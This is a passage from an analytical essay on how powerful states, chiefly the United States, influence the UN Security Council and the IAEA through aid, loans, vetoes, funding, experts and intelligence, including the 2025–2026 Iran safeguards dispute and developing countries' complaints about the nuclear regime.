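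The extra UN aid came mainly from UNICEF, the children's agency, whose payments to Council members rose by 63% in the busiest years. Every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been an American. Three of the other four agencies in the study showed no such pattern, and the UN Development Programme, which Americans had led until 2000, showed only a faint one. The pattern looks like American influence over an agency with no security role. However, donors earmark part of UNICEF's money for projects they choose, so the United States may only have been directing its own contributions. Kuziemko and Werker accept that their results do not show that the United States directed other countries' money.

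### Loans from the IMF and the World Bank

The IMF and the World Bank lend money that belongs to all their members, so favours from them would be more serious. *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) studied 197 countries between 1951 and 2004. Countries had an IMF programme in 34% of the years when they held an elected seat and in 28% of other years. Comparing each country only with itself over time reduces the gap to about four percentage points. The gap remained under many combinations of economic and political controls, but appeared only in low- and middle-income countries. During the Cold War it also appeared only in countries outside the two main alliances, which makes sense if NATO members would have voted with Washington anyway and Warsaw Pact members could not be bought.

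Elected members also get easier terms on IMF loans. *Politics and IMF Conditionality*, which covers up to 314 loan arrangements between 1992 and 2008, reports about 30% fewer conditions for countries on the Council. *Development aid and international politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009), which uses data on 157 countries from 1970 to 2004, found that elected members got more World Bank projects.

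Neither lender gave elected members larger loans, however. In the IMF study, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland suggest that the Fund's procedures may limit how far its shareholders can use it for political ends. They also tried Kuziemko and Werker's measure of important years and found no clear sign that a seat brought more IMF programmes in those years. This weakens the case for straightforward vote-buying. They propose instead that the large shareholders like every elected member to owe them a favour in case an important vote comes up.

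The World Bank's founding treaty allows it to consider only economic factors in its decisions. It breaks that rule if it approves projects because a country has a seat on the Council, whereas the United States can spend its own aid budget as it likes. The extra World Bank projects are therefore better evidence of capture than the extra American aid, even though the sums may be modest. As in the model by Malis and colleagues, the Bank could approve them without an order from Washington.

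Other powerful countries may do the same. Japan is a leading shareholder in the Asian Development Bank, whose loans to Asian countries rose by around 30% while they were on the Council, according to a study by Lim and Vreeland cited in *The Determinants of Election to the United Nations Security Council* (Dreher, Gould and colleagues, 2014).

### Rewards for voting with Washington

The early studies covered which countries held a seat, but not how they voted. Dreher, Lang and colleagues used a record of 36,550 individual votes. Elected members that voted with the United States on every resolution in a given year received about 42% more American aid, 51% more in IMF loans and 51% more in World Bank loans. Members that disagreed even once got no clear increase in any of the three. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant for American aid and IMF loans, but not for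 World Bank loans.

The increase in IMF loans is compatible with the earlier finding that loan size did not change, because the newer study counts years without a loan as zero. Its figure therefore combines the chance of getting a loan with the size of the loan. The newer study also separates loyal members from disloyal ones, whose results had largely cancelled each other out. When Dreher, Lang and colleagues grouped all elected members together, they too found no clear effect on IMF lending.

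They argue that the United States chooses the source of the money to avoid trouble at home. Congress is more likely to question aid to an unfriendly government than aid to a friendly one. Paying an unfriendly government through the IMF and the World Bank is less visible, and other shareholders bear part of the cost. When Jordan, an ally, joined the Council in 2014, its American aid more than doubled and its loans from the two lenders stayed flat. Bangladesh was moving away from American positions at the UN when it served in 1978 and 1979. Its American aid fell in 1979, but its IMF loan commitments rose from zero to $85 million that year and $400 million the next. In December 1979 it voted for a resolution calling on Iran to free its American hostages.

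If Washington uses the lenders this way only occasionally, they can keep their reputation for neutrality, as in Stone's account of the IMF. But the evidence is indirect. A government in financial trouble might need a loan and also avoid offending the United States, without any bargain between the two. Dreher, Lang and colleagues found that their results held after controlling for how closely each country voted with Washington in the General Assembly, but they accept that some unmeasured factor could still affect the results. No one can observe how a country would have voted without the money.

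### Whether elections distort the results

One objection to all these studies is that countries do not join the Council at random. If the United States helped its favourite aid recipients to win seats, the link between seats and aid would be weak evidence that seats bring aid. Regional groups of countries choose most of the candidates, and the General Assembly usually approves them.

Dreher, Gould and colleagues examined 180 of these elections between 1970 and 2005. The only pattern they found in every region and period was that a country's chances improved if it had waited its turn. Countries with large populations also did better. American economic aid did not predict who won, but in the 20% of elections where the regional group failed to settle on a candidate, countries that received American military aid were more likely to win. Kuziemko and Werker included military aid in their American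 total, so this link could explain a small part of their result.

The fixed term is a better defence than the way countries join. A country has to leave after two years however well it gets on with Washington, and its extra aid largely disappears when it leaves. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland also tested whether IMF loans might be helping countries win seats, and found no sign of it. Their test used factors that help a country get elected but have no obvious link to the loans, such as the number of peacekeepers it provides.

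A later replication, *Foreign aid funnel?*, used a computer to shuffle the dates of Council membership into many false but plausible histories, then compared the link between seats and aid in the real history with the links in the false ones. This test is demanding, and in other fields it has exposed many standard results as false positives. Here it "largely validates existing findings". *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) reported that countries that give more aid win seats more often. That finding concerns rich candidates and does not undermine studies of countries that receive aid.

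### Yemen in 1990 and Iraq in 2003

The United States has also punished elected members. On November 29, 1990, the Council voted to authorise force against Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait. Yemen, then an elected member, voted against the resolution. The US secretary of state, James Baker, sent Yemen's ambassador a note calling this "the most expensive vote you have ever cast". The United States then cut all of its $70 million in aid to Yemen, and Yemen went six years without an IMF programme, as Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland recount.

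The aid cut is strong evidence of punishment because Baker announced the reason. The lack of an IMF programme is weaker evidence, since Yemen had only just formed from two states and fought a civil war in 1994. The United States did not need Yemen's vote, as the resolution passed with 12 votes in favour, so the cut probably served mainly as a warning to others. China, which could have vetoed the resolution, abstained. According to a US congressman quoted by Dreher, Lang and colleagues, the administration unblocked a $140 million World Bank loan to China immediately afterwards.

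Such threats have continued. After the 2017 vote on Jerusalem, President Trump complained of countries that took American money and then voted against the United States in the Council. "We're watching those votes," he said, in remarks quoted in *The Geoeconomics of Imports*.

But money and threats failed when the United States most wanted votes. Early in 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain sought a second resolution to clear the way for the invasion of Iraq. With Bulgaria they had four votes, and they needed five more from the six undecided members: Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan. Kuziemko and Werker quote a press report that American officials made "promises of rich rewards", and American intelligence eavesdropped on some of the undecided delegations. Guinea had already benefited from its seat. Its World Bank money rose by $145 million in 2001, the year it won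 election, and in 2002 it voted for the resolution that gave Iraq a last chance to disarm.

In March 2003 the sponsors withdrew the draft resolution on Iraq without a vote. They still lacked a majority, and France had said it would use its veto. The governments that held out faced strong opposition to the war at home, which aid could not easily outweigh. At least one of them was also punished less severely than Yemen, since Chile signed a free-trade agreement with the United States that June.

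The failure shows that the United States cannot buy the Council's support on an issue that other governments care about as much as it does. The elected members denied it the Council's approval for invading Iraq, but it invaded anyway. Such failures are easy to miss in voting records because governments seldom call a vote they expect to lose.

### The veto over the Secretary-General

Each permanent member can also block a candidate for Secretary-General, the head of the UN's secretariat. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Council's recommendation, which is subject to the veto. In November 1996, 14 of the Council's 15 members voted to give Boutros Boutros-Ghali of Egypt a second term. The United States, which had clashed with him over Bosnia and accused him of failing to reform the UN, cast the only vote against. The Council chose Kofi Annan of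 Ghana the following month.

China used the same power in 1981, when it blocked a third term as Secretary-General for Kurt Waldheim of Austria through 16 ballots. The United States blocked his rival, Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania, and the Council eventually chose Javier Pérez de Cuéllar of Peru.

A Secretary-General who wants a second term has good reason not to anger any of the five permanent members. Kofi Annan called the invasion of Iraq illegal in 2004, during his second term, when he could hardly expect a third. A single non-renewable term would remove this source of pressure, though the five would still choose who got the job.

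In 2026 the Council has been unable to agree on a successor to António Guterres, whose term ends on December 31. The early stages of the selection are fairly open. Candidates publish a statement of their aims, disclose who is funding their campaigns and answer questions in public, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. The Council then holds secret straw polls, in which each member marks a candidate "encourage" or "discourage". Permanent members' ballots are a different colour, so the results show how many of them voted "discourage" but not which ones.

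ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives the results of the tenth poll, held on November 30, for four of the eight candidates.

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among the discouraging votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
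| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan, who heads the UN's trade body, has more than the nine votes she needs, and only the permanent members stand in her way. As of December 4 there was still no winner. The Charter does not provide for a deadlock (Massoud 2026, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*). Some diplomats expect a UN under-secretary-general to act as caretaker. In 1950, when the Soviet Union vetoed a new term for Trygve Lie of Norway, the General Assembly extended his existing term without the Council's recommendation. The Soviet Union refused to deal with him, and he resigned in 1952.

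Grossi's candidacy is the most relevant to inspections because he has been running for UN Secretary-General while heading the IAEA. Three permanent members discouraged him in the November poll, so at least one of the United States, Britain and France voted against him. He received only seven votes in favour, too few to win even without the veto. The ballot was secret and the members' reasons are unknown, and nothing in the results shows that he changed an inspection finding to win support. But while his agency was reporting on Iran, over which the permanent members are deeply divided, he needed the approval of all five for his next job.

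## The IAEA: dependence on member states for money, experts and intelligence

The IAEA, the usual model for an AI agency, opened in Vienna in 1957 and has more than 180 members. Grossi has led it since 2019. It promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and uses accounting, inspections and monitoring, together called safeguards, to look for diverted nuclear material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 obliges nearly all its parties to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The exceptions are the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, where inspectors visit only facilities that the government has offered. The agency therefore seldom has to judge the nuclear work of the United States, its strongest member, and any bias towards it would show mainly in how the agency treats America's friends and enemies.

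### The Board and the director-general

The agency's founding treaty, the Statute, gives most decisions to a Board of Governors with 35 seats. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members it considers most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member from each region that the ten leave out. In practice this fills 13 seats. The United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Germany, Japan, Canada and India can count on a place. The General Conference, in which all members meet every September, elects the other 22 by regional quota. These members serve two years and cannot serve two elected terms in a row.

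The founders gave the advanced states near-permanent seats on the Board largely because they expected the agency to rely on those states for uranium, equipment and specialists. Politics also affects which states get these seats. In 1977 the Board gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt instead of apartheid South Africa, which had a far larger nuclear industry.

Each Board member has one vote and nobody has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast for and against, so abstentions make a resolution easier to pass. Approving the budget takes a two-thirds majority. The United States has one of the 35 votes, or less than 3%, compared with 16.5% at the IMF, so it has to win over other governments on every contested question.

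The Board also appoints the director-general by a two-thirds majority, so if all 35 members vote, any 12 can block a candidate. The General Conference then confirms the choice. The term lasts four years, and the Board can renew it without limit. The first director-general was an American congressman, Sterling Cole, and his successors have come from Sweden (twice), Egypt, Japan and Argentina. Americans have long held the post of deputy for management, which covers budgets, staff and purchasing. Like the IMF's treaty, the Statute forbids governments to try to influence the staff. It also forbids the director-general and staff to take instructions from any government.

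### Money, and threats to withhold it

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is about €439 million, counting one dollar as one euro, as the agency's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) does. Safeguards take about €172 million (39%). The scale is based on the UN's, but sets the basic rate for the largest contributor, the United States, at 25% rather than the UN's 22%. The Congressional Research Service's *IAEA Budget and U.S. Contributions* (2020) estimated that the country gave about $200 million a year in assessed and voluntary contributions combined. A quarter of the regular budget would be only a little over half of that sum, so Washington chose the purpose of much of the rest.

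The agency needs voluntary money partly because its richest members held down its regular budget. John Carlson and John Tilemann, who was chief of staff to two directors-general, give the history in The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. From the 1980s the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of large Western contributors, held UN budgets flat in real terms, and later flat in cash, so that inflation reduced their value every year. Meanwhile, members asked the agency for more and harder inspections. Governments that had refused to enlarge the common budget then paid separately for the programmes they thought vital. Carlson and Tilemann warn that this can give donors too much influence over the agency's priorities. They name the United States as a long-standing donor and China as an increasingly significant one.

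The two countries together owe 45% of the regular budget, so China's share must be close to 20%. Both have increasingly paid late. In June 2026 Grossi told the Board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half the members had not yet paid, including some of the largest contributors, according to the European Union's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026). The only penalty is that a member loses its vote once it owes two years' dues, so a large contributor can cause a crisis well before then. Carlson and Tilemann call the delays bullying, although they do not connect them to any particular demand.

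Washington has used its money and membership to press for a decision at least twice. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was under safeguards. The Board condemned the attack, and the next year the General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. The United States walked out, suspended its participation and withheld its payments. It returned in 1983, after the director-general, Hans Blix, certified with the Board's support that Israel was still a full member. In September 2025 Iran withdrew a draft resolution against attacks on nuclear sites shortly before the General Conference was to vote on it. Diplomats told the Associated Press that the United States had lobbied hard against the draft and raised the possibility of cutting the agency's funding. Both times the pressure protected an American ally, and in 2025 the United States itself, from a political decision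 by other governments, and neither case involved a change to inspectors' findings.

### Experts, equipment and laboratories

The regular budget pays for inspectors and routine visits but leaves little for developing new tools. In 1977 the United States set up a support programme to help develop them, which it runs from an office at Brookhaven National Laboratory. More than 20 governments and the European Commission now have similar programmes.

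A task usually begins with the agency's safeguards department in Vienna. The department publishes a list of its needs, such as a surveillance camera whose images nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and sends proposals to one or more of the support programmes. In the American programme, the Brookhaven office works out which laboratory or company could do the job and at what cost. A committee from the State, Energy and Defense departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission then decides whether to pay. The laboratory builds and tests the device, and the agency then runs its own tests and decides whether inspectors may use it. Donor governments cannot order the agency to adopt a tool, but they choose which needs to fund, so a need that interests none of them may wait for years.

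Member states also lend the agency experts. These "cost-free experts" work in Vienna under the agency's managers while a government pays their salaries. They must follow the agency's rules on confidentiality and outside instructions, but many expect to return to jobs at home, and the agency cannot easily replace them from its own budget. Inspectors also train in donor countries. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the United States designed its first nuclear weapons, every IAEA inspector since 1980 has taken a course there in measuring nuclear material.

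The agency has protected itself best in its laboratory work. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, which pick up particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. The agency analyses some of these samples at its own laboratories in Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and sends others to a network of laboratories in member states, among them the United States, Russia, China, France and Japan. It removes the names of the country and site from the samples, and sends samples from the same place to more than one laboratory. A government that wanted to falsify a result would not know which sample to falsify, and a second laboratory would probably contradict it. The agency relied entirely on outsiders to measure single particles until 2011, when it acquired its own instrument.

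The IAEA has less protection for its supply of satellite images. It buys most of them from companies, several of them American, and Washington can restrict what those companies sell. In March 2025, Washington suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images that the US government had paid for.

If the United States left, inspections would continue at first, since the inspectors work for the agency and already have their equipment. The loss of a quarter of the regular budget would probably hurt first, because most of that money pays for staff. American-funded experts would leave as their contracts ended. Over several years the agency would run short of new instruments, and of parts and technical help for American designs. Other members could replace much of this if they were willing to pay, but they would find American intelligence much harder to replace.

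### Intelligence from member states

The Statute invites members to give the agency any information they think would help it. For decades this mattered little, because inspectors mainly checked the material that states declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear activities. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, then asked governments for intelligence, and in 1992 the Board confirmed that he could demand "special inspections" of undeclared sites.

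The agency compares this third-party information with its own measurements, purchased satellite images, trade records, scientific publications and reports from other governments. It asks the accused state to explain and, if doubt remains, to allow a visit. How well this works depends on whether the agency can test the claim itself.

North Korea was the first serious test. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times over some years. American satellite photographs then showed two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that appeared to hold undeclared waste. In February 1993 Blix asked for a special inspection, and the Board looked at the photographs in a closed session. North Korea refused the inspection, accused the agency of serving the United States and announced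 that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April. The agency had found the discrepancy in the samples through its own inspections, which is good evidence against the charge of bias, although it relied partly on American laboratories to analyse them.

Ten years later the agency rejected the Bush administration's evidence that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The agency asked for the evidence in December 2002 but received copies of the documents only in February 2003. Its staff found within a day or so that they were crude forgeries. One letter, dated October 2000, carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. On March 7 Mohamed ElBaradei, the director-general, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic and that the agency had found no sign of a revived Iraqi nuclear programme. The United States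 invaded two weeks later. The agency reached an independent finding when Washington cared most about the answer, but the delay shows that a government supplying documents can control when inspectors see them, even if the inspectors are then free to examine them.

The alleged weapons studies in Iran were much harder to check. In 2005 American officials showed the agency documents, reportedly from an Iranian laptop, about explosives tests and the redesign of a missile's nose cone to carry what looked like a nuclear warhead. The United States restricted what the agency could pass on. In 2008 ElBaradei reported that the agency had seen some of the documents but did not have copies to give Iran. Iran called the documents forgeries and complained, fairly, that it could not respond to evidence it was not allowed to read.

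In November 2011, under ElBaradei's successor, the Japanese diplomat Yukiya Amano, the agency judged the information "overall, credible". It cited more than a thousand pages of documents, reports from over ten member states, interviews and its own investigations. Robert Kelley, an American engineer and former senior inspector, objected that much of the material was old and some of the new claims were poorly supported. Governments that made the same claim may also have got it from the same source. In its final assessment in December 2015, the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 that went no further than studies. It found that some activity had continued afterwards, but saw no credible sign of any after 2009. The Board then closed the inquiry.

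In January 2018 Israeli agents stole about 55,000 pages of documents and a similar number of computer files from a warehouse in Tehran. Israel used this archive to reopen the question of Iran's past nuclear work, arguing that Iran had hidden it, and gave material to the agency. Amano answered demands for quick action by saying that the agency did not take any information at face value. In February 2019 inspectors visited a second Tehran warehouse, which Israel had publicly named. In 2020 they visited two other suspected sites, after Iran had kept them out for months. Samples from all three sites contained uranium particles that Iran had not declared.

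Israeli intelligence influenced where the inspectors looked, but a forged document could not have put uranium in the agency's samples, so the finding is far stronger than one based on the archive alone. Relying on intelligence still biases the choice of targets, because governments spy mostly on their enemies and seldom share secrets about their friends. Russia made a similar argument from 2012, when it objected to the agency's growing use of intelligence to decide how closely to inspect each country.

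### Pressure on the director-general

ElBaradei made enemies in the Bush administration by rejecting the case against Iraq and by being cautious over Iran. In December 2004 the *Washington Post* reported that American officials had dozens of intercepted calls between him and Iranian diplomats, and were searching them for grounds to remove him. Officials who had read the transcripts told the newspaper that the calls contained no evidence of wrongdoing. Publicly, the United States argued that nobody should lead the agency for more than two terms, a principle the Geneva Group supported.

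The American campaign to replace ElBaradei failed. The United States sounded out Australia's foreign minister, Alexander Downer, but he did not run, and nobody else had come forward when nominations closed. The United States needed 11 allies on the Board to block ElBaradei's reappointment and could not find them, whereas in 1996 its veto alone had been enough to deny Boutros-Ghali a second term as UN Secretary-General. In June 2005 it dropped its opposition, and the Board reappointed ElBaradei without a vote. He and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize that October.

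Amano's case is more awkward for the agency. He won the post in July 2009 with 23 votes against 11 for Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa, exactly the two-thirds he needed. In an October 2009 cable that WikiLeaks later released, the US mission in Vienna reported that Amano had described himself as "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and Iran. According to the same cable, he also thought he would have to make concessions to developing countries, which expected him to be fair-minded and independent.

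The cable is better evidence than Olney's letter about the railroad commission, because it reports what Amano himself promised. Still, he had just won with American help and had reason to flatter American diplomats, and diplomats like to report success. Amano's later record is mixed. The 2011 report was harsher on Iran than ElBaradei had been willing to be. But after President Trump abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018, the agency under Amano kept reporting for another year that Iran was staying within the deal's limits, which undercut the administration's case.

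Grossi was running for UN Secretary-General while he headed the agency. At the Security Council on October 27, 2026, he urged Iran to let his inspectors in without delay. That same week, the Council held its seventh straw poll on the UN post, and he came second behind Grynspan (Idiart 2026, *Qué reveló la séptima votación por la ONU*).

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

On May 31, 2025 the agency sent its members an assessment of Iran. The agency concluded that the three sites where inspectors had found uranium traces had belonged to a secret, organized nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had never given a technically credible account of the material. On June 12 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on June 22.

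Iran suspended cooperation later that month, citing concern for the safety of its sites and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. The Board then passed another resolution, after which Iran renounced an inspection agreement it had reached with Grossi in Cairo. A second war began on February 28, 2026, and stopped all inspections until early June, when inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant.

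Grossi told the Board that month that the agency had gone almost a year without access to the bombed sites (IAEA, 2026). It could no longer account for material there, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. Much of that material was enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. The Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) cites Grossi's estimate that it could make as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them.

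On September 9, 2026, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to an Associated Press story based on diplomats' accounts of the closed meeting (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*). The table shows this vote alongside the earlier ones.

| Date | For | Against | Abstaining | Decision |
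|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 4, 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | Report Iran to the Security Council |
| June 12, 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Find Iran in non-compliance |
| November 20, 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Demand information and access |
| June 10, 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Repeat the demand |
| September 9, 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Report Iran to the Security Council |

Russia and China voted for the referral in 2006 and against all four later resolutions. The same 35 governments sat on the Board from November 2025 to September 2026, so the support gained over those months came from members that had abstained. They may have lost patience with Iran or given in to Western lobbying, but there is little evidence of which because the meetings are secret.

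The referral has had little practical effect so far. In 2006 the Security Council responded with demands and then sanctions. This time China and Russia can veto any new measures, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action as unlikely. The UN sanctions from the earlier dispute had already returned in 2025.

### The charge of bias and how to test it

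Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, called the September resolution a "political tool" that had destroyed confidence in the agency's impartiality. In November he argued that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

Russia's ambassador made a fuller case at the June meeting, in *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation* (Ulyanov, 2026). He pointed out that inspectors had regularly visited Iran's declared sites before the attacks and had detected no diversion of material. He argued that the safeguards agreement contains no rules for a country under bombardment, and that Iran could reasonably ask for guarantees against further attacks before readmitting inspectors. He accused the United States, Britain,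 France and Germany, which had drafted the resolution, of exploiting a Western majority on the Board.

The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and the European countries other than Russia do not hold the majority of seats he described. Under the regional quotas, they have roughly 15 of the 35. They have a majority of the votes cast when many others abstain, as happened in 2025, but the 23 votes in September required substantial support from other countries.

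Grossi answers that Iran is legally obliged to grant access and that the agency applies the same standards to all. He told the Board in June 2026 that an attack on any nuclear facility was unacceptable and that the agency had no "double or triple standards" on nuclear safety. In June 2025, during the first war, he also weakened the case for it by telling CNN that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon.

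Iran's argument that the Board reversed cause and effect applies to only part of the Board's case. The uranium traces, and Iran's failure to explain them, came years before the attacks. The argument is much stronger for the damaged sites, where inspectors lost access because of the attacks, but it does not explain why Iran has also withheld updated reports on its nuclear material.

Ulyanov himself praised Grossi for trying to give an objective account, and directed his anger at the governments on the Board. The distinction matters because capturing the inspectors would leave different evidence from influencing the Board. If the United States had captured the inspectors, one would expect altered sample results, Iranian explanations that staff had ignored, or a report reworded after an American call. Russia and China are well placed to expose such things because they have nationals on the staff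 and laboratories in the sampling network, but neither has produced evidence that the sample results were false.

The Board's treatment of other countries gives more support to the charge of bias. In 2004 South Korea, an American ally, admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%, and had separated a little plutonium in the 1980s. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance or report it to the Security Council. Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the agency's safeguards department at the time, later argued that it should have done both. There were good reasons for leniency, since the quantities were minute and South Korea disclosed the work and cooperated, while Iran had hidden a much larger programme for 18 years. But South Korea had broken the same type of agreement as Iran, and its allies on the Board made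 sure that it faced few consequences.

The Board has also responded differently to attacks on nuclear sites depending on the attacker. In 2022 it passed three resolutions that deplored Russia's actions at nuclear sites in Ukraine, including its seizure of the Zaporizhzhia power plant. It passed none against the United States or Israel after they attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Ukraine had asked for inspectors, while Iran was keeping them out. That difference may justify the demands on Iran, but it hardly explains the Board's silence about Iran's attackers. The Statute does not oblige the Board to condemn anyone, so the silence broke no rule, but it does suggest that the United States can protect itself and its allies through other governments' votes, even when it cannot change the inspectors' findings.

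Outsiders could judge the inspectors' independence better if they could read the drafts, laboratory results and correspondence behind each report. The agency keeps most of these confidential, partly because states would not otherwise give inspectors details of their nuclear plants. Board members receive the finished reports but not the full evidence, so a government that suspects bias often has to rely on leaks or its own intelligence.

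## Developing countries' complaint against the nuclear regime, and its return over AI

Few developing countries go as far as Iran in accusing the IAEA's inspectors of bias. Their older complaint is that the nuclear rules themselves are unfair. Two large groups of governments usually make this complaint. The Non-Aligned Movement, with about 120 members, began in the Cold War among countries that had joined neither bloc. The Group of 77 (G77), which now has more than 130 members, negotiates for developing countries at the UN and often issues joint statements with China.

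Developing countries' argument starts from the NPT, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. The treaty requires inspections only in the states without weapons. The five promised to work towards disarmament, but decades later they still have their arsenals. The IAEA funds inspections from compulsory dues, while its help with peaceful nuclear technology depends on donations. Exporting countries have also formed groups that withhold technology, sometimes from states that follow all the rules.

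### India's objections in the 1950s

The complaint is older than the NPT. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to pool nuclear material for peaceful use. In *Control of Nuclear Energy*, a speech to India's parliament in May 1954, Nehru accepted that inspection was necessary and said India would limit its own freedom if others did the same. But he wanted to know who would run the agency, and expected a small body "with the great powers sitting in it and lording it over". He added that the United States had plenty of other energy, while India was desperately short of it. Rich countries could therefore restrict atomic energy everywhere, including at home, and lose much less than India would.

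In 1956 more than 80 states met in New York to settle the IAEA's Statute. Several developing countries likened the proposed safeguards to neo-colonialism, according to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*. One clause would have let the agency take custody of any plutonium a country did not need for its reactors. Homi Bhabha, who led India's nuclear programme, objected that "23 gentlemen in Vienna", meaning the future Board, would dominate every state that accepted help. France and Switzerland found a compromise.

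However, India helped design the agency as one of the twelve countries that drafted the Statute. It devised the formula for Board seats that the agency still uses, which gave India a near-permanent place. It also had a private reason to oppose safeguards on natural uranium, because it planned to use that fuel in its CIRUS reactor. India used plutonium from CIRUS in its first nuclear explosion in 1974.

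Fischer writes that the Western founders wanted to stop developing countries from using their votes in the General Conference to expand technical aid too far. Under the Statute, the Conference can send back a budget but cannot change it. The drafters also put the cost of inspections into the compulsory dues, while aid came to rely mainly on voluntary contributions.

India put its case more fully in a note to Washington, apparently from 1960, published by the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents. India argued that the agency's controls would apply only to countries that asked for help, which were almost by definition the less industrialised ones. Countries that had recently escaped colonial rule feared losing their independence again. India said it would accept a system that applied to all nations, including the great powers.

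### The NPT bargain and today's grievances

The NPT of 1968, by contrast, exempted the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. In return, it promised the others access to peaceful nuclear technology and negotiations towards disarmament. India refused to join. In explaining the refusal, Kumar (2020), in *NPT@50*, recalls five principles for the treaty that the UN General Assembly had called for in 1965, including an "acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations".

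The states that did join still ask for the balance India wanted. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Safeguards* (2025) calls on the five nuclear-weapon states to accept full inspections like everyone else, and insists that voluntary measures must not become legal duties. The second demand mainly concerns the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information. The movement also complains of leaks of confidential information, which are serious for governments that open their nuclear plants to foreigners.

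The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Republic of Uganda* (2026), delivered at the NPT review conference that April, calls the five states' obligation to disarm "neither optional nor conditional". New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired in February without a successor. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, so the five have done more than their critics usually acknowledge. But the United States and Russia made almost all of those cuts, and China's arsenal is growing.

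Developing countries complain that the agency's technical cooperation is underfunded. Unfunded technical projects came to about €59 million in 2025, nearly 60% of the Technical Cooperation Fund's budget, according to G77 and China (2025). In another statement that year, G77 and China (2025) said that the fund had not been "Sufficient, Assured and Predictable". The safeguards department, by contrast, has a legal claim to its share of the dues, even when large contributors pay late. But rich members pay most of those dues, and the agency has long charged poorer members a reduced share of the cost of safeguards, a discount that developing countries want to keep.

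The best-known export club is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the United States and other exporters set up after India's 1974 test. In 1992 it decided to refuse nuclear trade with countries that did not accept inspections on all their nuclear activities, according to the World Nuclear Association's *India, China & NPT*. The Non-Aligned Movement accepts that rule and wants suppliers to refuse countries outside the NPT. But it regards restrictions on countries that have accepted full inspections as a breach of the treaty's promise of access.

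Most of these grievances concern the treaty's terms and the agency's finances, so they are poor evidence of capture. In the April 2026 statement, the Non-Aligned Movement expressed "full confidence in the impartiality and professionalism of the IAEA" and directed its criticism at states that tried to politicize it. Iran belongs to the movement, but Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) told the Board in September that the agency's own reporting was "politically influenced".

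Developing countries can also change what the secretariat does. For some time they had objected to the phrase "holistic or integrated approach to safety-security-safeguards" because they feared it would make inspection requirements a condition of buying small reactors. According to the *Statement of the G-77 and China* (2026), the secretariat has told members that it no longer uses the phrase in its safety and security reports. The change was small, but the G77 won it without having most of the money or technology.

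### India, Iran and the nuclear deal

The best-known case of possible American pressure on a developing country's vote at the IAEA involved India between 2005 and 2008. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to open civilian nuclear trade. India had nuclear weapons and was outside the NPT, so the deal needed a change in American law and an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States also wanted the IAEA's Board to act against Iran, and India had a seat on the Board.

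On September 13 Bush met Singh in New York. Rediff, an Indian news site, reported that the two sides had not planned a separate meeting, but Washington asked for one at the last moment to press India on Iran. American officials told the site that Congress would probably reject the deal if India was unhelpful, but denied that they were holding the deal hostage.

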